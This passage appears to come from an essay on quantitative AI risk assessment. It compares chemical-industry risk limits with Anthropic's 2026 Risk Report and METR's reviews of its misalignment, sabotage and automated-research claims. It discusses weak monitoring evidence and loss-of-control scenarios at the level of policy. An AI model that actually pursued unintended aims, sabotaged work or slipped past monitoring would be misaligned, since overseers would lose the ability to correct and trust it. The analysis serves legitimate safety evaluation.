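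| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ | Passes |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴ | Unclear |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻³ | Fails |

Assessors need a finer estimate only for the middle row. But this assumes they have chosen the right band, and the Dutch and British figures for exploding tanks differed by up to two bands.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

AI companies mostly describe their risks in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general and that Anthropic does not know about. Another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment, if it existed, would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

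Readers could turn these words into very different numbers. One might take them to mean a 5% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance of preventing the harm. If a misaligned model would always cause a catastrophe unless stopped, that leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe. Another reader might take them to mean 0.1% and 80%, which leaves 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. If the 2% and 0.02% were annual risks, the first reader would put the developer at 100 times HSE's limit and the second would put it exactly at the limit.

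Anthropic bases its rating of "very unlikely" on four arguments, which concern its earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. Each argument by itself supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion if they are independent. If all four rest on the same mistaken belief about how models behave, combining them adds much less, just as a second water pump adds little protection if it shares a faulty power supply with the first.

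Overall, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. It had called the risk "very low" in February, and according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), it raised the rating because of recent security incidents involving its models. The new rating doesn't show whether Anthropic now thinks the risk is twice as high or a hundred times as high.

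Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this conclusion for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. In the same way, an inspector might judge a chemical site safe because its tank is small, without knowing whether the valves work. That judgement would no longer hold if the company installed a larger tank, and AI developers keep releasing more capable models.

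The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the assessment would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. A reassuring result is weak evidence if the assessment would probably have produced it even when the risk was high. For example, someone might initially think there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If an assessment reports "low" in 95% of cases where the risk is low and 70% of cases where it is high, a report of "low" should reduce that 20% only to 16%. If it reports "low" in just 10% of the high-risk cases, the figure should fall below 3%.

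Anthropic left some examples from its internal version of the report out of the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outsider who read only the public version would have been too reassured.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report for their review, which they described as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. The reviewers report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions.

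METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in March, when it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but not negligible. It called some of Anthropic's supporting claims weak, and would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use.

In May, METR (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the same model automating research. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do that research.

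METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) draws on extensive private data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Experts could disagree about whether a model had crossed this threshold, just as they can with a risk limit, although capability thresholds are supposed to be easier to apply.

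### False precision

The first objection to numerical estimates is the lack of accidents. If a type of accident has not happened in T years of observation, the record shows with 95% confidence only that its frequency is below about 3/T a year. Showing from the record alone that a frequency is below 1 in 5,000 a year would take 15,000 years of observing an unchanged system without an accident, but developers replace AI models within months. A figure such as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for a deadly cyberattack is therefore mostly judgement, though it looks like a measurement. Uijt de Haag and colleagues warn that even in the chemical industry, people may treat the output of a prescribed program as accurate and ignore the uncertainty.

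Nuclear engineers also lacked 15,000 years of records, so they estimated the likelihood of accidents that had never happened by breaking each accident down into failures they had already seen. If 100 similar pumps run for 30 years and each fails about once a century, engineers will see around 30 failures. That is enough to estimate the pumps' failure rate fairly well, and they can combine it with the rates for other parts.

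This reply works less well for AI. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers cannot divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, as they can with a power network. A model may also fail in ways its designers did not foresee, and its behaviour can change whenever the developer retrains it. For misuse, a developer can test the model's safeguards thousands of times, though the results apply only if real attackers behave like the testers. Developers can test fewer parts of a loss-of-control scenario this way. In the worked example, loss of control caused 95% of the expected deaths, so the total depended mainly on the figure with the least evidence.

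An assessment may also leave out entire routes to harm. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. Omitting dangers makes the estimated total risk too low, but it also makes a verbal rating such as "low risk" less reliable, because that rating depends on which dangers the assessors considered.

Rough figures can still help to rank hazards. The worked example gave 10 expected deaths a year for loss of control and 0.5 for biological misuse, so the order would reverse only if the loss-of-control estimate were more than 20 times too high. That is a useful margin, but Dutch and British figures for exploding tanks differed by a larger factor, even though the analysts had decades of industrial experience to draw on.

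Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Van Xanten and colleagues traced the Dutch figure for LPG tankers to old studies of steam vessels, though this took an extensive investigation. If the Dutch manual had only called an explosion "very unlikely", they would have had no figure to trace or to compare with the British estimate, which was at least 40 times higher. Murray and colleagues' numbers are useful to critics for the same reason, though nobody should yet base a limit on them.

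An AI regulator could copy the Dutch and prescribe one method for every developer. Companies could no longer choose whichever risk model gave the lowest figure, and an inspector could repeat their calculations. But the Dutch software had begun to lag behind newer programs after about five years, in an industry where tanks change little from one decade to the next. A prescribed set of AI failure rates could be out of date within months. The regulator would do better to set the list of hazards, the units and the method for adding up the risks, and require developers to publish the evidence for each input and revise it with every new AI model.
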